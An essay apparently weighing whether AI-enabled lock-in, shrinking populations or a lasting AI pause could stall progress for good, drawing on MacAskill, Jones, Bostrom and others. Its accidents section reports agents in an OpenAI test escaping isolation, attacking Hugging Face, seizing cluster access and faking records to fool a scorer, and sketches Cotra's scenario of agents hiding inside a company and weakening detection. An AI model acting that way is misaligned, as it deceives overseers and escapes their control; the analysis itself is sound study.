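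An AGI could preserve a good constitution as reliably as a bad one. MacAskill suggests that the liberal values of the American founders might last for an extremely long time if the United States built them into AI-enforced institutions. Even then, people would be unable to correct any moral mistake that the designers of those institutions had missed. Slavery survived for more than seventy years under the US Constitution, and Americans had to amend the document to abolish it.

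A regime does not need all these tools on its first day. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on.

Suppose a government has a 5% chance of losing power in its first decade. If the chance stayed at 5% per decade, the government would have only about a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the chance were instead 5% in each period, with every period twice as long as the one before, it would have a 42% chance of lasting more than a million years. If the chance of losing power also halved with each period, the government would have about a 90% chance of never losing it.

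Under those last assumptions, the first ten years account for just over half of the total risk. The best time to remove such a government would be early, when its hold on power still looked temporary.

### How lock-in might fail

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) criticises the assumption that no rival would remain. He quotes a premise from the paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a single institution and enable it to defend itself. Schliesser calls it utopian to expect the great powers to choose world peace. He adds that political division has often coincided with a variety of ideas. The philosophers of China's Hundred Schools of Thought, for example, lived in the Warring States period. Since competing powers can use the same military technology, AI need not favour any one of them.

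This objection is strong against lock-in by agreement, but a single power could also arise by force. Schliesser himself observes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of long-lasting values resulted from conquest. MacAskill thinks that rapid AI progress could turn one country's small lead into a decisive one.

Lock-in doesn't strictly require a single ruler, either. If defence became much easier than attack, several regimes could each last indefinitely behind their own borders. MacAskill thinks this might happen if different groups settled different star systems. Rival governments could also make a treaty permanent if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would uphold it. A divided world still offers more hope of recovery, because some societies might stay free and take in people who escaped from the others.

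Lock-in might also fail through drift. Comparing copies repairs random damage, but it cannot repair a mistake in the original, because every copy contains the same mistake. Enforcers would also have to apply the constitution to cases its writers never imagined. After 500 years, the government could reload the original AGI and ask for a ruling, but the AGI's only information about the intervening centuries would come from the later systems it is supposed to check.

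A reader of MacAskill's LessWrong post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* objected that self-modification and newly designed minds would make societies less stable. MacAskill's essay gives the example of a religious zealot who alters his own mind so that no evidence can shake his faith. But other people could use the same technology to create minds that question everything. The technology would strengthen lock-in mainly where rulers could control who used it.

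The comparison with stagnation depends greatly on how long a regime lasts. If a worldwide tyranny had a 0.01% chance of collapsing each year, it would last 10,000 years on average. About 400 generations would suffer under it, but it would take up only 0.001% of a billion-year future. On the impersonal view, it would resemble a very long stagnation followed by recovery, if people could still rebuild when it fell. A regime is an AI catastrophe only if its annual chance of collapse is far below 0.01%, or keeps falling, as MacAskill's escape velocity requires.

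Rulers might also choose to change course. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out, so a regime can count as locked in even though its rulers could still reform it. MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might give up power or rethink his values. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because a dictator need never hear an opposing argument, and partly because sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic traits are more common among the people most likely to seize such power.

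To lock in a constitution, a government must also have the technical knowledge to give an AGI exactly the intended goal. A dictator who tried without that knowledge might lose power to a misaligned AI. Better methods for controlling AI systems' goals would therefore make a takeover by misaligned AI less likely, but would also make it easier for a human regime to entrench itself.

Even people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point of his own argument that this could be the most important century in history. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will happen. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, which would leave most of the uncertainty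 about humanity's long-run future unresolved in 2100.

### A regime that stops progress

An AI-enabled regime might end technological progress. New inventions have often destabilized existing powers, and a world government without rivals could ban them without falling behind anyone. If the ban held indefinitely, humanity would stagnate permanently. Alternatively, the regime might continue research until it had discovered everything worth discovering, after which no new invention could threaten it.

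Stagnation and an AI catastrophe can therefore be the same event. Anyone who wants faster AI as a cure for stagnation has to weigh that benefit against the chance that AI makes stagnation permanent. A regime that used AI to freeze technology belongs among the risks of building AI, and counting it again as a risk of slow progress would make delay look more dangerous than it is. If a government needed a permanent police state to enforce a ban on AI, however, the resulting lock-in would count against the ban.

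### Accidents short of catastrophe

People can usually recover from an AI accident that leaves them in charge, even if the damage is severe. They can switch off the system, repair what it broke and change how they build the next one. Such accidents are already common. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the research organisation METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

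The most serious public example is from July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tested how well its models could attack software. It ran many copies as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared server and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

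OpenAI did stop the agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company halted the tests, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and strengthened its security. But an earlier attempt at containment had failed. Staff had removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared server after an outage, which also wiped out a previous message board, but the agents had a new one by July 8.

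Luck also seems to have limited the damage. The attack died down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once. OpenAI's security alert came a week later, on July 19. By then, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computer clusters. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers.

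The recovery does not show that people could reverse a takeover. OpenAI's staff could end the incident because they still controlled the computers the agents ran on, which they would not after a takeover. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and all four depend on people being able to act on what they find. People can only investigate failures they survive, so neither the 44 known incidents nor a longer list of recoveries would show how the worst kind of failure would end.

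The agents also made little effort to hide from people. METR found false records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but all were small-scale, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives her personal view that the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on deceiving human investigators. She is unsure whether there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

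Cotra thinks AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within about six months of her writing. She describes how they might then recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company hands over more of its work to AI, the hidden group could come to control how the company develops future models. By then, governments and armies may depend on those models too.

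Cotra claims only that this could happen. If it did, people could reverse the early steps by shutting down one company's computers, provided they noticed in time. Later, they would have to switch off systems their governments and armies relied on, using information that those systems might have altered.

Accidents can make later disasters less likely if people learn from them. Cappelen and colleagues suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban on more powerful systems. But an accident can also lead governments to take measures they never reverse. Mass surveillance might help a government prevent another AI attack, but as MacAskill notes, it would also help those in power stay there. A government that introduced surveillance for ten years after an attack could use it during that time to secure another twenty years in power.

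## Whether a shrinking population could end growth for good

If women have fewer than about two children each on average, each generation is smaller than the last. If this continues indefinitely, standard models of economic growth predict that incomes will stop rising, even without a war, a plague or a tyrant. This is the most detailed argument that stagnation could be permanent.

### Why growth depends on the number of people

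Any number of people can use the same idea at once. A second drug factory needs its own machines, but it can use the same chemical formula as the first. One inventor can therefore raise everybody's income, and a larger population contains more inventors.

Ideas also seem to get harder to find. Karnofsky explains in Cold Takes' *Past and future of economic growth paper* that keeping innovation at the same rate therefore takes more and more researchers. Education and extra research jobs can supply them for a while, but in the long run only a growing population can.

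### The Empty Planet

In *The End of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) works out what happens if the population shrinks instead. He defines the stock of ideas, *A*, so that income per person is proportional to it. In his simplest model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of people, so income per person would grow at a constant rate forever if the population stayed constant.

Now let the population shrink at a rate η (eta). If ideas grow at a rate *g* today, they grow at *g* × e^(−η*t*) after *t* years. Adding up all that growth from now to the end of time gives *g*/η, so ideas approach a ceiling of

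*A** = *A*₀ × exp(*g*/η).

With *g* = 2% and η = 1%, the ceiling is e², or about 7.4 times today's level.

The ceiling is lower if ideas get harder to find. Jones then makes the growth rate of ideas proportional to *N*^λ × *A*^(−β), where *N* is the population. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to more researchers, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The same kind of sum gives

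*A** = *A*₀ × (1 + β*g*/(λη))^(1/β).

With β = 3 and λ = 1, the ceiling falls from 7.4 to about 1.9 times today's level. A β of 3 means after productivity doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. Jones takes this value from case studies by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which also fit β = 2 with λ = 0.75.

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. Incomes would stagnate permanently at a level above today's, while the population would shrink until humanity went extinct.

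The result holds only if the population keeps shrinking. A small but constant population would keep having ideas, and its income would rise without limit, though ever more slowly. With β = 2, λ = 0.75 and initial growth of 1% a year, income per person after a century would be 73% higher than today with a constant population, and 63% higher with one that shrank by 0.5% a year. After a thousand years, it would be 4.6 times today's level with the constant population and 2.5 times with the shrinking one. Over the first hundred years, growth would slow far more because ideas get harder to find than because there are fewer people.

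Fewer people would each inherit more buildings and machines, but this is unlikely to compensate for the shrinking population, because Jones notes that capital wears out at 3% to 5% a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1% at most. His model also makes the optimistic assumption that nobody ever forgets an idea. If knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall. Jones mentions Tasmania, whose people lost technology over thousands of years, though the economist who used that example doubted that it mattered much for the world as a whole.

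### How acting too late could trap a society

Parents don't take into account that their children's ideas will benefit strangers, so in Jones's model they have fewer children than would be best for everyone. In his main example, families' choices shrink the population by 0.5% a year. An ideal planner who took over these choices early enough would make the population grow by 1.16% a year, and income per person would then rise by 0.43% a year indefinitely.

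A planner who took over too late would make a different choice. Once there are many ideas and few people, an extra person adds very little to the stock of ideas, so the planner has less reason to want more children. In Jones's example, once productivity growth has slowed to about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. By the time the planner prefers a shrinking population, income per person can rise only another 31%.

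If productivity growth starts at 1% a year and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, the turning point in Jones's equations comes after about 240 years, when about 30% of the original population would be left.

People beyond the turning point could still have more children. If their numbers grew by 1.16% a year for any reason, innovation would speed up again. The planner rejects this because she serves a single generation, which cares about its descendants but discounts the future at 1.11% a year. If the discount rate were below about 0.98% and the other numbers stayed the same, the trap would disappear, because she would want a growing population even if the extra people produced no new ideas. People who took the impersonal view, and so did not discount later lives, would not be trapped in this model. Jones's trap therefore depends on what later generations value, which could change.

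### Birth rates now and later

The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the world's fertility rate at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 around 1990. In its main projection, the population peaks at 10.29 billion in 2084 and declines only slightly by 2100.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an earlier peak of about nine billion, around 2056. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they used recent birth records to estimate that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19 births per woman. They estimate that 2.20 would keep the population stable, and admit that the gap is within the margin of error. Very low fertility has also spread beyond rich countries. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico.

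Their forecast is close to the UN's low scenario. In that scenario, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), the population falls from 8.9 billion in 2053 to 7.0 billion in 2100. That is a fall of about 0.5% a year, the same rate as in Jones's main example.

UN projections end in 2100. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso ask what happens after that if the whole world averages 1.6 children per pair of adults, the current US figure according to the book's extract in Literary Hub. Each generation would be 80% as large as the last. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, about 11% of the population would remain.

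Spears and Geruso see little reason to expect birth rates to recover by themselves. Two-thirds of people already live in countries with too few births to sustain their populations. Jones explains that birth rates need not correct themselves, because the difference between slightly more and slightly fewer than two children decides whether humanity grows or shrinks but has no special importance to a family.

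In *If something can't go on forever, it will stop*, the economist John Quiggin (2025) is unconvinced, pointing out that the population will fall towards zero only if fertility stays below replacement indefinitely. At 1.6 children per couple, it would take about 41 generations for ten billion people to dwindle to one million. Low fertility in most countries is only a few generations old, so there is little evidence yet on whether it could last for forty.

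### Whether large families would take over

Large families produce a disproportionate share of the next generation. Suppose one woman has four children and another has none. The average is two, but every child comes from a family of four. If those children inherit some tendency to have large families, fertility should rise over time.

Collins and Page (2018) added this effect to the UN's forecasting model in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. Twin and family studies in modern societies attribute roughly 20% to 40% of the variation in fertility to genes, so Collins and Page assumed 30%. Under their assumptions, the average child comes from a family with one more child than the average woman has. Fertility therefore rises by about 0.3 children per generation in countries that have completed the move to small families. At that rate, a country at 1.6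 children per woman would return to 2.1 in about fifty years.

When Collins and Page included the inheritance of fertility, their median forecast for world fertility in 2095–2100 rose from 1.82 to 2.21, and their forecast for the population in 2100 rose from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. World fertility has already fallen to about 2.21, the level they expected at the end of the century. Selection works over generations, so this doesn't refute the mechanism, but other forces have clearly been stronger so far. Collins and Page warned that cultural change could speed up or slow down the recovery.

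Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, raise two objections. One is that high-fertility groups are having fewer children too. They compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries and found that the number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups within India, defined by region, religion, education and whether the women lived in towns. In the United States, completed fertility fell by about 20% among both religious and non-religious women between the 1940s and 1970s birth cohorts.

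Their other objection is that many children do not follow their parents. Let *F* be the average number of daughters in the high-fertility group, and *p* the share of those daughters who have large families themselves. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

*p* × *F* < 1.

In an example where people can also join the high-fertility group, women in that group have 1.2 daughters on average and other women have 0.33. 80% of the high-fertility group's daughters stay in it, and 25% of the other women's daughters join it. The total population still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, but it would grow if 82% stayed. Arenberg and colleagues show that inheritance of high fertility doesn't guarantee a recovery, but not that a recovery is unlikely.

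### A long pause that ends

In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that in about 40 years innovation will pause and the economy will decline, both for several centuries. He expects the population to then rise again because insular groups with high fertility, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, will keep growing. He compares them to the Christians of the declining Roman Empire.

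The Amish show how quickly such a group can grow. According to *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, they numbered about 5,000 in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, even though many left. They grew by an average of about 4.3% a year. At the same pace there would be a billion Amish by about 2200, and at half the pace by about 2390.

With more than six children per family, or about three daughters, the Amish would keep growing even if more than half of their children left. The condition Arenberg and colleagues derived does not threaten them at their present birth rate, but it would if their families became much smaller, as families in many other groups have. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan is confident that selection will end the population decline quickly. Hanson is less sure, and one of the two researchers who wrote the heritability paper said on Overcoming Bias that his doubts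 were fair.

More people would not immediately mean more innovation either. In Jones's model everyone has some chance of producing an idea, which may be far from true of groups that resist new technology. But some people who left these groups would presumably become scientists, and later generations might change their attitudes to technology. If Hanson is right, humanity loses several centuries of progress and perhaps much of its present culture, but growth resumes.

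### What policy could do

Government attempts to raise birth rates have largely failed, Le Page reports in *Think of the children*, an article about Spears and Geruso's book. Jones's calculations suggest that keeping the population steady would require people to spend about 23% of their time having, raising and educating children, up from the 12.5% he assumes they spend now. The long-run optimum for the planner in his model would take 46%.

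Societies could also have more of their people do research. If one person in 500 does research now and the share gradually rises to one in 20, the number of researchers would stay at or above today's level until the population had fallen by 96%, which takes about 320 years at 1% a year. *Ultimate resource peaking* argues that less discrimination and a greater focus on innovation could prolong rapid progress, although growth in living standards would probably still slow eventually. It adds that a world of ten billion people living sustainably, with technology still slowly improving, would be no reason to panic.

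### AI researchers as a substitute for people

Jones says his results are not a forecast, and names AI as one development that could prove the model wrong. If AI produced enough ideas, incomes could keep rising while the population fell. Ending death from ageing would have a similar effect, because the population could grow despite few births. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts economic decline unless people first build full AGI or end ageing.

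Jones's equations also indicate how much AI would need to help. With β = 2 and λ = 0.75, productivity can keep growing by 1% a year only if total research effort grows by about 2.7% a year. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, research effort per person must grow by about 3.2% a year, doubling every 22 years. AI tools could provide some of that growth by making human scientists faster. AI systems that did research by themselves could provide far more, since people can build computers much faster than they can raise and train scientists.

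A shrinking population is therefore a good reason to want AI that can do research at some point, but a weaker reason to want it soon. A pause in AI doesn't cause the decline in births, and people could pursue the other remedies during a pause. The decline makes a delay dangerous only if the population shrinks until too few people remain to build advanced AI. Nobody knows how many people that would take, but even in the UN's low scenario the world would have about as many people in 2100 as it had in 2011.

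A long wait would still have drawbacks. The population would be older, and having fewer researchers might slow progress on AI safety, which is the purpose of waiting. Wood Mackenzie expects shrinking workforces to increase the incentive to invest in automation. That would make it harder to sustain a ban on AI for centuries.

### How long before recovery becomes difficult

The table shows how long different stages of the decline would take, counting from the year the population starts to shrink. It uses β = 2, λ = 0.75 and initial productivity growth of 1% a year.

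| Stage | Population shrinks 0.5% a year | Population shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas are halfway to their ceiling | 133 years | 73 years |
| Productivity growth falls to 0.1% a year | about 240 years | about 165 years |
| Nine billion people become one billion | about 440 years | about 220 years |
| Nine billion people become one million | about 1,820 years | about 910 years |

Jones gives the same 133 years for the halfway point. He mentions a population decline of 1% in the surrounding text, but his formula gives 133 years only for a decline of 0.5%.

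The decline may start earlier in the countries that produce most new ideas. The UN counted 63 countries and territories whose populations had peaked before 2024, and they hold 28% of the world's people. But other countries can train more scientists, and Jones expects that the whole world's population may eventually be the one that matters.

In *With a Whimper*, Spears and Geruso (2023) worry that over the next few centuries the complex global economy might not survive, or that humanity might shrink until it could be wiped out by a threat that a larger population would survive. Either could end the chance of recovery long before the point shown in the last row of the table. Without such a disaster, the earliest candidate for a point of no return is Jones's turning point, and people could still choose to reverse the decline after it. A 20-year pause in AI would use up about a twelfth of the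 240 years before that point.

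## Whether a stagnant or collapsed civilization could start growing again

Growth has faded in many societies, and it has always started again somewhere in the world, though often centuries later and in a different society. If stagnation were worldwide, there might be no society outside it to restart growth.

### After earlier bursts of growth

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), the Chinese used paper money, printed books in large numbers and smelted iron with coal, centuries before Europeans did. Invaders took the north in 1127, and the Mongols had conquered the rest by 1279. The Chinese kept inventing things after that, but income per person began a long, steady rise only in the second half of the twentieth century. By then, China could import much of the technology it needed.

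Between about the eighth and thirteenth centuries, scholars in Baghdad, Cairo and Córdoba did much of the world's best work in mathematics, astronomy and medicine. Historians disagree about when and why this Islamic Golden Age faded. Europeans translated many of the Arabic texts into Latin, and the scientific revolution of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries took place in Europe.

The city of Rome had about a million inhabitants from AD 1 to 200. It did not grow that large again until the 1930s, according to the *End Notes* to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*. Western Europe as a whole recovered much sooner, under new kingdoms and self-governing towns. The historian Walter Scheidel, whom MacAskill cites, argues that the empire's fall helped in the end, because nobody managed to reunite Europe and rival states had to compete.

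Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but leaves open whether this time is different. One possible difference is that in all three earlier slowdowns, other societies remained independent, and people there kept using the old knowledge and eventually added to it.

In *Enlarging the Bounds of Human Empire*, DeLong blames oligarchy for the failure of growth before 1500. He argues that many easy improvements were available, but the elites who controlled society's resources gained more by using those resources to exploit other people. If he is right, a stagnant society could have the knowledge and capable engineers it needed and still not restart growth, because its rulers preferred things as they were.

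### MacAskill's estimates of likelihood and length

In his book, MacAskill estimated about a one-in-three chance that the world would tend towards stagnation this century. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he called that figure "a little high", though not wildly so. Like Jones, he thinks growth could stall because ideas get harder to find and the number of researchers cannot keep rising. As he understands the standard models, the world has roughly another century's worth of progress at today's pace before growth levels off.

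MacAskill thinks the main way out of stagnation is AI that can do research, so stagnation is mostly a concern for people who expect such AI to take a long time. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive within three to five years. If that is plausible, a slowdown caused by a shortage of researchers is less likely than he thought in 2022, though this argument doesn't cover a slowdown that governments impose on AI.

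On length, the book gives an example. Suppose a stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting two centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years. Its expected length is

0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180 years.

The unlikely long case contributes 1,000 of those years. If its probability were 2%, the expected length would fall to about 400 years. So most of the disagreement about the expected length is about what could prevent growth for thousands of years. MacAskill suggests a single global culture hostile to science, a world government, a shrinking population, or a series of catastrophes that each interrupt the recovery from the last.

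### How much depends on independent societies

MacAskill is hopeful mainly because only one country has to restart growth at some point. If its income per person then rose by 2% a year, it would be about seven times richer after a century. Other countries would have a strong incentive to copy it.

How much this helps depends on whether different societies really make separate attempts. Suppose the world has 20 societies, each with a 2% chance per century of restarting growth. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

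1 − 0.98^20 = 33% in a century,

and 1 − 0.98^200 = 98% in ten centuries. If the same laws and attitudes prevail everywhere, so that all 20 restart together or not at all, the figures are 2% and 18%.

Even a few holdouts would make a large difference to the chance of renewed growth. If 17 societies follow the same course and three each follow their own, the world has four independent chances.

| How the 20 societies behave | Restart within a century | Restart within ten centuries | Average wait |
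|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 33% | 98% | 300 years |
| 17 move together, three are independent | 8% | 55% | 1,300 years |
| All move together | 2% | 18% | 5,000 years |

The 2% figure is invented, and a lower one would weaken the argument. At 0.1% per century, the chance that at least one of 20 independent societies would restart growth within ten centuries is only 18%, the same as for a uniform world at 2%.

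A long stagnation would itself be evidence that societies move together. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that the 20 societies are all independent and that they all move together, and give growth an 18% chance of restarting in the first century. If growth has not restarted after a thousand years, she should be about 98% sure that the societies move together, and should give growth less than a 3% chance of restarting in the next century.

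The largest uncertainty is how uniform the world would become and how long it would stay that way. MacAskill writes in the notes to What We Owe The Future that most countries are moving towards Western values, but at different speeds, so some are growing further apart for now. He expects most of them to converge if the trends continue. Countries can also avoid the same technology without a world government. For example, no government has openly cloned a human being, though several could probably learn how.

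A culture could prevent growth for ten thousand years only if it stayed uniform throughout. Every government would have to pass up the wealth and military power that renewed growth could bring, and no dissenting group could grow large enough to matter. People have no experience of a worldwide culture that stable.

Independent societies might also be too small to recover alone. In Jones's model, with λ = 0.75, a country with a twentieth of the world's researchers would produce new ideas only about a tenth as fast as all of them together. It could resume research and still grow very slowly, unless other countries joined in or machines did much of the work.

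Renewed growth might not restore humanity's earlier prospects. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he was agnostic about whether people's values would be better or worse after centuries of stagnation. He worries that liberal democracy is fragile and that growth might resume under another system. A dictatorship that led the revival might also be the first to build advanced AI, which it could then use to stay in power.

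### Rebuilding after a collapse

Survivors of a war or plague could face a harder task, because they would have to recover the old level of technology before they could improve on it.

The survivors would start with many advantages. According to the notes to What We Owe The Future, there are at least 230,000 libraries in countries, such as Mexico, Indonesia and South Africa, that have no defence alliance with a nuclear power. About two billion people in developing countries live in small farming households, so many survivors would know how to grow food without large machines. They would also have the seeds of modern crops, which took farmers thousands of years to breed. Australia produces about six times as many calories as its people eat, and New Zealand about four times as many.

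Most disasters would also leave far more survivors than people imagine. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated that an all-out nuclear war between Russia and NATO would kill 51 million people, not counting any famine caused by smoke blocking the sun. She later argued that even much deadlier disasters would probably not lead directly to extinction, because survivors could live on stored food while they learned to farm.

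If a disaster killed 99% of today's population, about 80 million people would remain, which MacAskill's notes roughly estimate was the world population in 2500 BC. But Matthew van der Merwe, whom MacAskill credits in the notes, doubts that the comparison is exact. MacAskill uses his own weight as an analogy. He was healthy at 20 kilograms when he was six, but would surely die if he shrank to that weight now. Similarly, a society built for eight billion people might not function with 80 million, even though smaller societies once managed well.

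MacAskill finds Hiroshima's recovery encouraging. *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten post on his book, recounts that some trains ran the day after the atomic bomb fell and that 30% of homes had power within two weeks. MacAskill admits in his notes that he chose strikingly fast examples and that parts of the city lay in ruins for years. Hiroshima could also draw on help from the rest of Japan, whereas after a global collapse there might be no undamaged region to send engineers, food or spare parts.

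Fuel may be the most serious obstacle to rebuilding industry. Lewis Dartnell, who has written about how survivors could rebuild civilization, describes the first Industrial Revolution as a loop. Miners used steam engines to pump water out of coal mines, ironmakers used the coal to make iron, and engineers used the iron to build more steam engines. People improved the engines only after building and running many inefficient ones, which required plenty of cheap coal. Miners have since removed most of the easily reached coal.

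Survivors could burn charcoal instead of coal, as Brazil's steel industry does. But according to *Book Review*, MacAskill is unsure whether people relying on charcoal could develop efficient engines again. He takes more comfort from the few large coal deposits that remain near the surface, which might be enough to industrialize one more time. He wants people to leave them in the ground to limit climate change and to keep them for survivors. If survivors used them up, a second collapse would be much harder to recover from than the first.

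Oil matters less at the start, because Britain industrialized before it had an oil industry. Survivors would also find enormous amounts of steel, copper and aluminium in abandoned cities. Melting scrap takes less energy than making metal from ore, and wind and water could drive simple machines and generators without coal. But these supplies would not last forever. According to MacAskill's notes, reinforced concrete starts to degrade after about 20 years. Solar panels would eventually fail too, and making new ones requires much of the industry survivors would be trying to rebuild.

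Nobody knows how long recovery would take. MacAskill acknowledges that people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were still not close to industrializing. He thinks survivors of a collapse would face fewer barriers, because they would know that industry was possible and could read how earlier people had built it. That is a good reason to expect recovery, but a weaker reason to expect it within a few centuries.

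### How a pause in AI could become permanent

A society can also know how to resume something and keep deciding not to. Bostrom warned in 2026 that a brief moratorium on AI might become permanent without anyone formally making it so. Officials might sincerely plan to launch superintelligence on a certain date, then postpone it each time the date arrives.

He adds that this could happen even if every official were consistent. The people in charge might always have many years left to live and prefer to wait for decades. Once those decades have passed, a new group in the same position may have its own reasons for delay.

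In Bostrom's timing model, however, changing the people in charge would not cause endless delay. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people with 60 years left to live would launch once the risk of catastrophe fell to about 13%. Their successors would accept the same risk and have no reason to postpone again. Delay would continue only if each new group demanded more safety than the last or kept expecting progress that never came.

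A ban that governments review regularly would have to be renewed many times to last. Suppose they reconsider it every ten years, with a 90% chance of renewal each time. It would have a 35% chance of lasting a century but only about a one in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a 99.3% chance of renewal each time. A ban could become that secure if opposition to AI became part of people's identity, or if the organisation that enforced it became too powerful to abolish.

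The danger also depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom compares three cases:

- One developer slows down. A company that is ahead of its competitors spends some of its lead on extra precautions. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But leads last only a few months at present, and so would the pause.
- One government imposes a moratorium. It could last longer than it should, especially if it results from a political movement that makes the very idea of superintelligence shameful. Officials who impose it for technical reasons would find it easier to lift. If they exempt the military, AI work may simply move there.
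- Many governments agree to a prohibition. This carries the greatest risk of a permanent ban, because under tight enforcement nobody anywhere could continue the work. The enforcers might also become the beginnings of a worldwide totalitarian system. With loose enforcement, the least cooperative states and secret projects would carry on.

Competition could end a worldwide stagnation or a ban on AI. Bostrom thinks it would probably prevent endless postponement, and he worries most about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. But competition could also end a ban before anyone had made AI safer. If 20 states could each build advanced AI, and each had an independent 2% chance per year of abandoning the ban, there would be a 33% chance in any given year that at least one would do so, and the ban would last about three years on average.

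A 20-year pause therefore needs cooperation that is strong enough to last but not so strong that the pause becomes permanent. Bostrom mentions one compromise in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. A fixed end date would help because development could resume unless governments agreed to extend the pause.

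Enforcing a pause might also become more intrusive over time. If hardware and algorithms keep improving, people may eventually be able to run dangerous models on ordinary computers. Inspectors would then have to watch millions of machines instead of a few large data centres. After fifty years, a treaty that began with modest powers could require far greater ones or become impossible to enforce.

### A world government without rivals

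The notes to What We Owe The Future cite 2008 work by the economist Bryan Caplan on how future technology could make totalitarian rule last much longer. Caplan argued that such rule would be especially stable if it covered the whole world. Past totalitarian states had to either stay open, which let their citizens see that people elsewhere were freer and richer, or close themselves off and risk falling behind in wealth and weapons. Japan's rulers, for example, kept their country mostly closed for more than two centuries, but abandoned the policy after American warships arrived in 1853.

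A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its citizens would have no freer country to compare with their own, and its rulers could let technology stagnate without fearing a stronger army.

Caplan's argument gives a reason to expect a totalitarian world government to last if one arose, but doesn't show that one is likely to arise. An international agreement on AI could be a step towards one, but inspecting data centres is a much narrower power than controlling what people say, where they work and whom they meet. The risk would grow if the inspectors gained an army, or if member states could no longer leave.

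### A ban on AI and the end of progress

Even under a permanent ban on advanced AI, other research could continue. Governments could recruit more researchers from places where poverty now keeps talented people out of science. MacAskill suggested to 80,000 Hours that governments search for such people as systematically as football clubs scout for players.

Human abilities might also improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban with no end date, have proposed creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity make the transition to superintelligence safely. Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay, so people can support an indefinite ban without wanting it to be permanent.

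Without AI, however, growth might still run out for the reasons Jones gives. If a pause had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent worldwide ban, and growth had a 40% chance of ending for good under such a ban, the pause would carry a 2% risk of permanent stagnation. A pause by one company would carry far less risk, because it would end as soon as a competitor caught up.

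## Whether standing still raises the total risk of catastrophe

Even if growth would always resume eventually, a war or an engineered plague could destroy civilization first. The longer stagnation lasts, the more likely this becomes. If the risk is 0.1% a year, civilization has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

### How dangerous the world already is

Natural disasters account for very little of that danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the risk from natural hazards is below one in 870,000 per year, based on the record of past catastrophes and the typical survival of mammal species. At that rate, humanity would have about a 99.9% chance of surviving natural hazards through a thousand-year stagnation.

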